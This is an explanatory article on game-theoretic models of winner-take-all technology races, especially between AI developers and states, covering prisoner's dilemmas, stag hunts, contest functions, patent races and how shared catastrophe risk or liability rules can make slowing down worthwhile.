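# Game-theoretic models of winner-take-all technology races and the incentive to slow down

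## The basic game: one prize, two speeds and a shared risk

In a winner-take-all technology race, the first competitor to finish a new technology gets all, or nearly all, of the prize, which may be profit, market leadership or military advantage. Economists have long studied such races between firms, and strategists have studied them between states. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly applied the same tools to the companies and countries that develop artificial intelligence. These tools come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A "game" consists of the players, the options open to each, and the payoff each receives under every combination of options.

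Speed raises a competitor's chance of finishing first, but it may also raise the chance of a disaster, such as a weapon that goes off by accident or an AI system that its makers cannot control. The risk is shared if the disaster would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it. All of them might then prefer a slower race and still not slow down, because each expects the others to press ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two firms that choose their speed at every date, starts from this worry. Whether the worry is justified depends on the numbers, as a small example shows.

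### Two developers

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each picks one of two speeds, Slow or Race, without knowing the other's choice. If both pick the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance. The chance of disaster is 5% if both go slow, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. In a disaster, neither gets the prize and each loses a further amount, D. The numbers are illustrative, and D has no fixed value because most of the argument depends on its size.

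A developer's expected payoff (its average result if the same situation came up many times) is the prize times the chance of winning it times the chance that no disaster happens, minus D times the chance of disaster. If both developers go slowly, each has an expected payoff of 100 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5, minus 0.05D. If only one races, its expected payoff is 100 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5, minus 0.25D. The other two rows of the table follow from the same formula.

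| A developer's position | Chance of winning if no disaster | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff | D = 0 | D = 120 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 50% | 5% | 47.5 − 0.05D | 47.5 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Races, the other goes slow | 90% | 25% | 67.5 − 0.25D | 67.5 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| Goes slow, the other races | 10% | 25% | 7.5 − 0.25D | 7.5 | −22.5 | −42.5 |
| Both race | 50% | 40% | 30 − 0.4D | 30 | −18 | −50 |

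### Three games in one table

The first case is D = 0, where a disaster destroys the prize and does no other harm. If the rival goes slow, a developer gets 67.5 by racing and 47.5 by going slow. If the rival races, the developer gets 30 by racing and 7.5 by going slow. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers race and get 30 each, although they would get 47.5 each if both went slow.

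That pair of choices is also an equilibrium, because neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. Both going slow is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff by 20, from 47.5 to 67.5, by defecting, which here means racing while the other side keeps to an agreed or expected slower pace. The other side would lose 40.

A game of this form is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each better off confessing whatever the other does. The order of the four payoffs defines the game. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation to defect (67.5), the reward for mutual restraint (47.5), the punishment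 for mutual defection (30) and the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone (7.5). In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) caution against putting much weight on the numbers in their own payoff tables beyond that order. Here the order stays the same for every D below 100.

At D = 120, a developer facing a slow rival now does better by going slow (41.5) than by racing (37.5). Against a racing rival, racing still loses less, 18 instead of 22.5. Each developer does best by matching the other's speed, so neither speed is dominant. The game has two equilibria, both slow and both race, and both developers prefer the slow one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

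In a stag hunt, a developer has no incentive to race against a rival it expects to go slow, but it may doubt that the rival will go slow. At D = 120, going slow is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is more than roughly 53% likely to do the same. A developer that considers the two possibilities equally likely expects 9.75 from racing and 9.5 from going slow, so it races. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's term for the equilibrium favoured by this fifty-fifty test is "risk-dominant".) From a D of about 121 upwards, the same test favours going slow. Two developers can therefore end up racing even if both want the slow outcome and would stick to it once there.

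Above D = 150, going slow is the dominant strategy. At D = 200, if the rival is slow, going slow yields 37.5 and racing yields 17.5. If the rival races, going slow loses 42.5 and racing loses 50. A developer who goes slow against a racer still faces a one-in-four chance of disaster, but racing too would leave it worse off.

This assumes that both developers put the same figure on D, the loss from a disaster, but real competitors may well not. Suppose one puts D at 60 and the other at 120. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would go slow if its rival did, but it knows the first will race, so it races too. One developer who takes the danger lightly is therefore enough to make a more worried one race, unless the second puts D above 150. Writers disagree about which of these games real races resemble. Katzke and Futerman (2024), for example, describe the race between states to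 build superintelligent AI as a "trust dilemma", which is in effect a stag hunt.

### How much danger the second racer adds

The game is a stag hunt when D is between 100 and 150 because the gain and the added danger from racing depend on what the rival does. Against a slow rival, racing adds 20 to the expected prize and 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile until D reaches 100. Against a rival who is also racing, it adds 22.5 to the expected prize and only 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster, because the rival already creates much of the danger. Racing is then worthwhile until D reaches 150.

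These results depend on how much risk the second racer adds. If the second racer also added 20 points, for a total of 45%, both thresholds would be 100 and the game would never be a stag hunt. If the second racer added nothing, racing would be the best response to a rival who races, however bad the disaster, so restraint would never be dominant.

Published models cover both of these extremes. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers two players who each decide whether to start an AI system designing its own successors. A player who starts gains 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two such projects adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma when r = 3/4, while holding back is dominant when r = 3/2. If a second project adds no damage, because the process ruins either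 everyone or no one, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions.

Conitzer illustrates this with a duplex house that may contain extremely flammable materials. Either tenant, living there alone, would never light a candle. But if the neighbour lights candles anyway, the house will burn or not regardless of what the other tenant does, so that tenant might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it crazy that anyone would end up in this equilibrium, and his best guess is that they would get there by habit. The tenants had always lit tiny candles, which did no harm, and they kept expecting each other to light candles after only large ones were for sale.

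Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also assume that the risk is no greater when both sides accelerate than when one does. Their game is the closest published match to the one above. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to finish receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a cost of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a stag hunt (they say "coordination game") if it is smaller. With x at 10% and a gap of 100 between first and second, the threshold is c = 40. Against an accelerating rival, c does not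 affect the choice, because the country bears it either way. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium at any c. This strong result depends on one simplifying assumption, and Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if a second accelerating country increased the danger.

### What "winner-take-all" assumes

Frank and Cook's *Winner-Take-All Markets* describes markets in which the top performers earn vastly more than even close competitors and reward depends on relative rather than absolute performance. Frank gives the example of the tennis player Steffi Graf. Her game changed little while her rival Monica Seles was absent, but her quality relative to the field improved a good deal. A developer's position in a technology race can likewise worsen, even when its own work goes well, because someone else has sped up.

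Few contests are purely winner-take-all. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) measure the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). They find that when this advantage is smaller, the prospect of a less severe disaster is enough to make states prefer to pause.

Much of the pressure to race in the worked game's original table comes from the assumption that second place is worth nothing. If the winner instead takes 70 and the loser 30, with everything else unchanged, the lone racer's expected prize falls from 67.5 to 49.5, barely above the 47.5 that each gets when both go slow. The prisoner's dilemma then ends at D = 10 instead of 100, and restraint becomes dominant above D = 30 instead of 150.

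That assumption looks doubtful for current AI. The OECD reports that the number of developers at the frontier of model quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer stays there for only a few months. Researchers who model AI as a race for a single prize are usually thinking of a later development. Abraham and colleagues, for example, define artificial general intelligence as a break with existing AI that brings materially different payoffs. Nobody can yet use market data to check whether the payoffs would differ in this way.

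### No payoff for restraint

In the basic game, the slower side gets no share of the prize if it loses and no credit for the safety it provides. Suppose D = 50 and the rival goes slow. A developer gets 45 if it also goes slow and 55 if it races. Going slow lowers its expected prize by 20 and its expected damage by 10, for a net loss of 10. It also raises the rival's payoff from −5 to 45, but the developer receives none of that gain of 50.

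One remedy is a side payment, which one competitor makes to another on a condition, such as slowing down. Another is a common rule, a speed limit that binds every competitor. A common rule removes the two middle rows of the table, where only one developer races, and leaves a choice between both going slow and both racing. At every value of D, each developer does better when both go slow than when both race, by 17.5 + 0.35D.

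The classic illustration is the ice hockey helmet. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling quoted a 1969 magazine report that gave three reasons players would not choose to wear helmets: vanity, fear of ridicule, and a belief that a helmet would put its wearer at a disadvantage. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times says that players who skate without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. These choices are consistent, because a player who wears a helmet alone bears the whole disadvantage, while under a rule the disadvantage cancels out.

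If D is below 100, each developer would still gain by breaking the rule, so it needs enforcement. If D is between 100 and 150, a developer who is sure that the other will comply has no reason to cheat, so the main requirement is that each trusts the other to comply.

### Kinds of evidence

The thresholds depend on the 25% and the 90% chosen for the example, so no table like this can settle how an actual race will go. Formal models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Roussel and colleagues state that the method identifies stable outcomes and makes no claim about which strategy a player will choose. Abraham and colleagues list things their model leaves out, including the chance that a latecomer profits from the leader's work. A calibrated model replaces the round figures with estimates, so it can estimate how much rivalry adds to speed and danger, but errors in its inputs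 or equations will also make its results wrong.

In experiments, the researcher sets the payoffs so that players' behaviour can be compared with predictions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) did this with people, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same race. Only the winner faces the danger in that race, so the results are only indirect evidence about a risk that everyone shares. Governments may also behave differently from participants in an experiment.

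The Cold War had real stakes and involved the spying and deception that most models leave out. Historians can learn from its archives what planners believed about the other side and what they bought because of it, but not what would have happened had they chosen otherwise. The conduct of AI companies and governments up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence on the current race, but it is hard to interpret because there are few cases and a company that argues for slowing down may mostly be hoping that its rivals will slow down.

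## Why a single prize makes rivals spend too much

Rivals for a single prize can waste much of its value even when their speed endangers nobody. Effort costs money, and part of what each rival spends only cancels out what the others spend. Economists worked this out for lobbying and for patents, and later models of AI races build on their results. All these models need a contest function, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts or arrival dates into chances of winning.

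### Effort as a raffle

The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests for privileges such as a monopoly. In his simplest contest function, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. It works like a raffle in which each ticket costs 1 and nobody gets a refund.

Suppose the prize is worth V, one rival spends x, and the others together spend Y. The rival's expected payoff is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

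One more unit of spending costs 1 and adds V × Y/(x + Y)² to the expected prize, so the rival keeps spending until the addition falls to 1. If n identical rivals all do this, Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. The condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, which gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

In a lottery for a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each on tickets, and five rivals spend 16 each. Total spending rises from 50 to 80, and it approaches 100 as more rivals join. After subtracting its spending, each rival expects to gain 25 when there are two and 4 when there are five. If they all spent nothing and drew lots for the prize, each would expect 50 or 20, respectively. The overspending is an equilibrium result and doesn't depend on anyone misjudging the contest, so better information would not prevent it.

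The more a pact between two rivals would save, the more each gains by breaking it. If they agree to spend nothing, a coin toss decides the winner and each expects 50, but a rival who then spends a single cent is certain to win the whole prize of 100. Against a rival who spends y, the most profitable reply is √(Vy) − y, where V is the prize. If both have agreed to spend 1, a rival who cheats does best by spending 9, which wins 90% of the time and raises its payoff from 49 to 81. If they have agreed to spend 16, a cheating rival does best by spending 24, which raises its payoff only from 34 to 36.

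### How each contest function rewards effort

These results depend on how much one more ticket improves the odds. A common variation raises each rival's spending to a power R before calculating its share of the total, which is its chance of winning. Two rivals competing for a prize V of 100 then spend RV/4 each, which is 12.5 if R is one half, 25 if R is 1, and 50 if R is 2, where their combined spending equals the prize. The formula fails when R is above 2, because neither rival would pay more than 50 for an even chance of winning 100. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that an equilibrium still exists, but in mixed strategies, meaning that each rival picks its spending at random according to fixed odds.

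As R grows, a smaller edge decides the contest, until the highest effort always wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder gets anything. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100. No fixed bid can be part of an equilibrium, because a rival could top any bid below 100 by a cent, and a rival who was sure to lose would bid nothing. Each instead picks its bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time and breaks even on average, as does every other bid in the range. The two spend 100 between them on average, and in half of all contests they spend more than the prize is worth.

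In a third family of contest functions, only the difference between the rivals' efforts matters. A common form gives a rival with effort x, facing effort y, a chance of winning of 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y))), where k is the contest's sensitivity. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a similar formula to the arrival dates of three AI laboratories. At the sensitivity Gan fits, about 0.075 a month, a laboratory that arrives one month before both others has a 35% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. A one-year lead raises the chance to only about 55%.

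The table shows what one more unit of effort adds to the expected prize when two rivals are level and the prize is 100.

| Contest function | Gain when both spend 1 | Gain when both spend 25 | Equilibrium spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effort | 16.7 | 1.0 | 25 each |
| Share of squared effort (R = 2) | 30.0 | 2.0 | 50 each |
| Difference in effort, k = 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| Highest effort wins | 50.0 | 50.0 | Random, averaging 50 each |

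When the odds depend only on the difference in effort, tied rivals gain the same from one more unit however much they have already spent. With k at 0.02, that gain is always less than the unit's cost of 1, so neither rival spends anything and a pact to spend nothing would need no enforcement. When k is above 0.04, each rival gains by spending slightly more at any tie, so the two can never settle at the same level. A single prize therefore causes heavy spending only if the odds also respond strongly to effort, which they may not in a race decided mostly by luck.

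### Patent races

In a patent race, spending buys an earlier date. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, supposes that each firm pays an amount x at the start, and that this fixes h, its chance per year of a breakthrough for as long as nobody has succeeded. The first firm to succeed takes everything. If V is the value of the prize on the day of the invention, the expected payoff is

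V × h/(a + h + r) − x,

where a is the sum of the rivals' rates and r is the interest rate, which makes a later prize worth less. If r were zero and h were proportional to spending, this would be the raffle again. The interest rate acts like one more ticket holder, who wins whatever value the delay destroys.

Loury found that, once there are at least two firms, each further rival makes every firm spend less. The invention still comes sooner, because the firms' combined rate of discovery rises. Each firm also spends more than the firms would choose jointly, because it ignores how its own speed lowers the others' chances of winning. If returns to research spending increase at first, making small programmes inefficient, too many firms also enter, and they keep entering until expected profit is zero.

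Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reformulation under the same title, changed only the timing of the costs. A firm pays a fixed amount F at the start and then x per year until somebody wins, which gives an expected payoff of

(V × h − x)/(a + h + r) − F.

In the later version, each additional rival makes every firm spend more. A firm stops paying when anyone succeeds, so more rivals shorten the race and reduce the total cost of going fast. They also make waiting riskier, because another firm is more likely to win the prize first. In Loury's version, a firm spends the full amount whatever happens, and a new rival makes that spending less likely to pay off.

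An example shows both effects. The prize is 100, the interest rate is 5% and F is zero. Spending 4 gives a rate of 0.1 a year, and quadrupling the spending doubles the rate.

| Timing of costs | Rivals | Each firm spends | Each would spend under a joint plan | Average wait when racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start (Loury) | 2 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 years |
| All at the start (Loury) | 5 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 years |
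| Per year (Lee and Wilde) | 2 | 3.6 a year | 1.3 a year | 5.3 years |
| Per year (Lee and Wilde) | 5 | 5.1 a year | 0.7 a year | 1.8 years |

In Loury's version, total spending rises from about 25 with two firms to 38 with five, even though each firm spends less. In both versions, rivals overspend and adding competitors speeds up the race. The effect of an extra competitor on each firm's spending is much less certain, because its direction depends on when firms are assumed to pay their costs.

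Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) analysed races with and without luck. When luck plays a part, firms compete until one makes the discovery; otherwise, spending determines the date of invention, so the contest resembles the all-pay auction. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in a race without luck, the slightest advantage lets the leading firm behave as a monopolist and still keep its rivals out, so more potential competitors need not mean more laboratories at work.

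Reinganum pointed out in 1982 that firms in this group of models choose their investment once and cannot adjust it later. Fudenberg and colleagues argued that the versions involving luck are not races. In those versions, past research does not affect a firm's current chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead.

### Why a small lead can end a race

In the simplest model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and both firms learn at the same pace. The firm that starts earlier, even slightly, therefore stays ahead as long as both continue. The prize is large enough to cover the cost of one research programme, but if both firms continued to the end, they would lose money on average.

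The follower then quits immediately. If both firms carried on, the leader would be the first to reach the point where its experience makes continuing worthwhile even against an active rival. Nothing could drive it out after that, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the follower has no reason to spend anything on a race it expects to lose. This result is called ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small amount.

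The follower quits because only one firm can profitably stay and it can expect the leader to stay. Its chance of winning might still be almost as good as the leader's, because discovery is partly luck. If the prize could pay for both programmes, neither firm would leave.

#### Leapfrogging

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can become the favourite, which can happen when the research has stages. Suppose both firms are looking for a preliminary invention, after which a firm that pays 5 a year has a 20% yearly rate of completing the product. With the same prize and interest rate as before, a firm alone in this final stage expects (20 − 5)/(0.05 + 0.2) = 60. If its rival reaches the stage too, each expects (20 − 5)/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 33. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first may therefore push the former leader out and expect the full 60. That chance can keep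 the follower in the race even if the prize is too small to support both firms to the end.

Secrecy also allows leapfrogging. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In every period it can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Suppose one step costs 5, two steps cost 20, and the prize is worth 100. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they tie, each has an even chance of winning.

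Two firms that are level with three steps left will sprint. They finish in two periods, spend 80 between them, and expect a profit of 10 each. A firm with no rival would take three periods and spend 15. Competition brings the invention forward by one period and costs an extra 65.

When the leader is one step from the end and the follower is two, both randomise. If the leader expected the follower to quit, it would take the cheap step, but then the follower could sprint and tie. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit and the sprint would be wasted. With these numbers, the follower quits 70% of the time and sprints otherwise, while the leader sprints 60% of the time. The leader's expected payoff is 80 and the follower's is zero. If they were level with one step left, each would have an expected payoff of 30.

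A follower two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to one cheap step per period because it was sprinting only to stay ahead of a rival that could catch it. A bigger prize does not change this, but it makes level rivals sprint for longer.

Halving the delay before firms learn of each other's progress also halves the gap at which the follower gives up, and with no delay, any lead makes the follower give up. Better monitoring in this model therefore makes races shorter and leaves more of them to a single firm. *Preemption Games with Private Information* extends the theory to races in which rivals' progress stays secret and changes by chance. In its model, surprisingly, stronger patent rights need not make firms disclose more of their innovations.

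*Cooperating against Catastrophe* groups Christopher Harris and John Vickers's work from 1985 and 1987 with these models because its firms observe their rivals' progress and respond. Harris and Vickers let firms choose any level of effort instead of two fixed speeds. In their 1987 model, where progress is uncertain, the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap closes. The follower eases off gradually as it falls behind, which seems more realistic than dropping out once it is two steps behind. Fudenberg and colleagues also expected a follower with a tiny disadvantage to be in a position of some value, if discovery is uncertain enough and information slow enough.

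A leader may slow down out of pure self-interest, but only once its lead is safe. Close rivals have no such incentive, and a laggard that believes one lucky breakthrough could put it in front has good reason to keep going.

### When speed is worth paying for

"Too much" in these models means more than the rivals would jointly choose. That joint choice doesn't take account of customers, who may want the invention sooner. In the worked example with Loury's costs, two firms acting together would wait five years on average, while racing cuts the wait to 2.9 years. The racing speed would be right for society if the invention were worth about 450 to everyone combined, or four and a half times the prize. With costs paid per year, it would be right at about 220. If the invention is worth more than the figure for its cost model, even racing firms are too slow.

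Inventions are often worth far more than their inventors earn from them. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, review the reasons. The inventor pays to create an idea that others can then use for free, the idea inspires later work that no patent covers, and nobody can fully insure against research that fails. These problems lead to too little spending on research, unlike racing, which leads to too much.

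The measurements they cite suggest that the first force is usually stronger. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimate that the social return on research is at least twice the private return, after allowing for sales that firms take from each other. Jones and Summers estimate a social return of at least 20% a year. Bryan and Williams warn that the gap between social and private returns is extremely hard to estimate. The estimates are also averages over many kinds of research, so a particular race can still be wasteful when research as a whole is underfunded.

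How wasteful a race is depends largely on where the prize comes from. Bryan and Williams give the example of a heart drug only slightly better than those already on sale. It might capture nearly the whole market while adding little to anyone's health. Most of its maker's prize would then be money other firms used to earn, and a race to develop it would be close to Tullock's raffle, in which the tickets produce nothing.

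## When a shared risk of disaster makes slowing down worthwhile

In the two-developer game, a self-interested developer slows down if the loss from a disaster, D, exceeds 100 when the rival is slow, or 150 when the rival races. Researchers modeling the same choice for advanced AI have reached conclusions that look incompatible. In one model, no disaster is bad enough to stop the race, while in another, fear of disaster can make a state pause even as its rival speeds ahead. Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about the rival and about what happens to a side that holds back.

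### A race that somebody must win

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restraint therefore cannot keep AGI from arriving, though it can make the version that arrives less dangerous. Take the earlier figures again: the first country gains 100 and the other nothing, a country at the baseline pace has a 10% chance against an accelerating rival, and both bear a cost c if either accelerates. A country's expected payoffs are then:

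| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 50 | 10 − c |
| Accelerate | 90 − c | 50 − c |

A cost c above 40 deters a country from accelerating alone. If its rival accelerates, the country bears c whether or not it accelerates too, as both cells in the right-hand column show, so no value of c deters it.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose their pace again each round until AGI arrives, and meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI progress that may vary with their pace. Suppose c is 10, so that a lone accelerator comes out 30 ahead if AGI arrives. If each country must choose one pace permanently, mutual restraint lasts only if the baseline pace earns enough more than accelerating before AGI arrives. The extra return needed is 3.3 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 30 per round if the chance is 50%.

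Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can react to each other. Suppose both will accelerate permanently as soon as either does, a threat that game theorists call a "grim trigger", and that the returns before AGI arrives are the same at either pace. A country that accelerates first then has the advantage for only one round, but the cost c becomes certain, because both countries accelerate from then on until AGI arrives. The threat is a weaker deterrent when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, restraint holds when c is above 4, but if the chance is 50%, c must be above 20.

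Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving does not depend on the countries' pace, and they list this among their simplifications. Acceleration therefore changes who gets AGI first but not when, so the model leaves out the most obvious effect of going faster.

### How the disaster drops out of the comparison

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. Two states can each deploy AGI at any moment, and the first to do so ends the game. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise, disaster costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

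Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Suppose V is 100, π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 500. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. The follower's is −100, because it suffers the same damage from a disaster and has no chance of the prize. Each state would therefore rather lead than follow, even though the leader expects a loss.

The leader's payoff minus the follower's is πV − I, because the term with D is in both and cancels. A state therefore prefers leading whenever V is above I/π, which is 12.5 here, regardless of how large D is.

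Deployment breaks even only when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 137.5. If V is between 12.5 and 137.5, each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D to 1,000 raises the upper end to 262.5 without changing the lower end, so a worse disaster widens the region.

The algebra is right, but it compares leading only with following, and a state can follow only if its rival deploys. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −30, so a state that expected its rival to wait would wait too. Inside the suicide region, the two states are therefore in a stag hunt, and Tan has described its bad equilibrium. Tan explicitly assumes that the race has already begun and that each side takes the other's acceleration as given.

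Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this assumption matters. A nuclear state that does not strike first can expect peace, so Tan sets its payoff from waiting at zero. The value at which a first strike becomes worthwhile is then (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D and is the same as the break-even formula from the AI race. The size of the disaster deters a nuclear state because it expects peace if it waits, but it doesn't deter a state in Tan's race, which expects its rival to deploy if it waits.

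The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first then has an added benefit of D × 0.1, or 50, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. If it instead thought its rival's system was at least 94% likely to be safe, the same formula would favour letting the rival go first.

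#### Warning shots and liability

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not make competitors slow down, although some people expect it to frighten them into doing so. A warning shot raises each state's estimate of D, but D does not affect when a state prefers to lead. If each state thinks itself the safer one, a higher D even speeds up the race. A warning shot might also lower both states' confidence that AGI will be safe, π, but this has little effect. If π fell from 80% to 40%, the lower end of the suicide region would move only from 12.5 to 25.

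Tan makes an exception for a disaster that leads governments to change the payoffs. The stag hunt may allow another exception, because a visible disaster could convince each state that the other is now frightened enough to wait.

A penalty that only the deploying state pays does not cancel out when the state compares leading with following. If that state owes an extra 500 in a disaster, the value V at which it prefers to lead rises from 12.5 to 137.5. At that value, the expected prize just covers the investment and the state's own expected loss from a disaster. The state still expects to lose 100 by deploying because of the penalty, but it would expect to lose as much by following. Its rival would also lose 500 in a disaster, so a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 262.5. A liability of 1,000, or twice D, would make the deploying state wait for the same value.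 Tan calls this the "double liability rule".

No company or state could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, as Tan admits, and nobody could collect it afterwards. Tan therefore suggests a deposit that the developer pays beforehand and forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Because a developer that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose the deposit, Tan's formulas imply that it could be much smaller than the collateral, about 200 in this example. Sharing the prize would also close the suicide region, but only if the loser received almost 48% of it.

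### Pausing out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues reach the most hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built if it raced and no such risk if it paused, whatever the other state did. They base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers.

A state's chance of winning follows the logistic formula from the previous section, which depends only on the difference between the two states' positions. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's position, and the parameter σ sets how much luck matters. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.2, a state that races beats a rival that pauses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.2)), or 68%.

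Suppose a safe win is worth 100, a safe loss is worth nothing, and loss of control costs each state D. A lone racer expects 0.68 × (85 − 0.15D). The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| A state's position | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff | D = 50 | D = 150 | D = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Races, the other pauses | 10.2% | 57.7 − 0.102D | 52.6 | 42.4 | 32.3 |
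| Pauses, the other races | 10.2% | 32.1 − 0.102D | 27.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |
| Both race | 15% | 42.5 − 0.15D | 35.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

At D = 50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When D is above 76, neither state gains by racing against a rival that pauses, so the game becomes a stag hunt. When D is above 216, a state does better to pause even against a racer. Pausing cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to about 10%, because the state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely.

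That last result depends on how the model defines "pause". A pausing state still builds superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk of disaster. It beats a racer about a third of the time, and if both states pause, one of them still wins. If a pausing state could never beat a racer, a state facing a racer would have the same 15% chance of disaster whether it raced or paused, so racing would be its best response at any D. A mutual pause would still be an equilibrium above D = 233.

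The other parameters also move the thresholds considerably. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall from 76 and 216 to about 23 and 122. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, they rise to 159 and 886. σ only determines how reliably speed and capability lead to victory. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

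When one state is well ahead, both can end up pausing without having to trust each other. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both chose the same speed. Above D = 70, it pauses whatever its rival does, because it would probably win anyway. When D is between 70 and 157, the laggard still races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 157, the only equilibrium is for both to pause.

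### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple model to dispute the way people who think an agreement to slow down is hopeless usually describe the race. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. Otherwise, the first side to build it either wins or, with probability q, loses control of it and brings disaster on everyone.

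If its rival isn't building, a side should build only if the expected gain from winning outweighs the expected harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once q, the chance of disaster, is above 10%. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

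A commenter objected that the gain from winning could equal or exceed the loss from disaster. An individual leader might even hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save their own life. Such a leader would accept a much higher q than the public would.

The more a side fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. This fear doesn't change the threshold, because a rival that isn't building cannot win. Suppose winning is worth 100, disaster is worth −900 and q is 20%. If losing is worth −100, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If being dominated by the winner is as bad as disaster, that figure rises to 80%. A government that dreads losing could therefore race even if it would prefer that both sides pause.

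*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from an assumption made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The sudden leap in ability that such an advantage requires would also make the system harder to control. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Even a state that cares only about its own security therefore has reasons to prefer mutual restraint.

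Their payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, compared with 53% in the basic game with D at 120. They therefore say that verification (checking that the other side complies) could be far from perfect. The figures only illustrate their argument, and the threshold is low because they make mutual restraint five times as good as racing alone.

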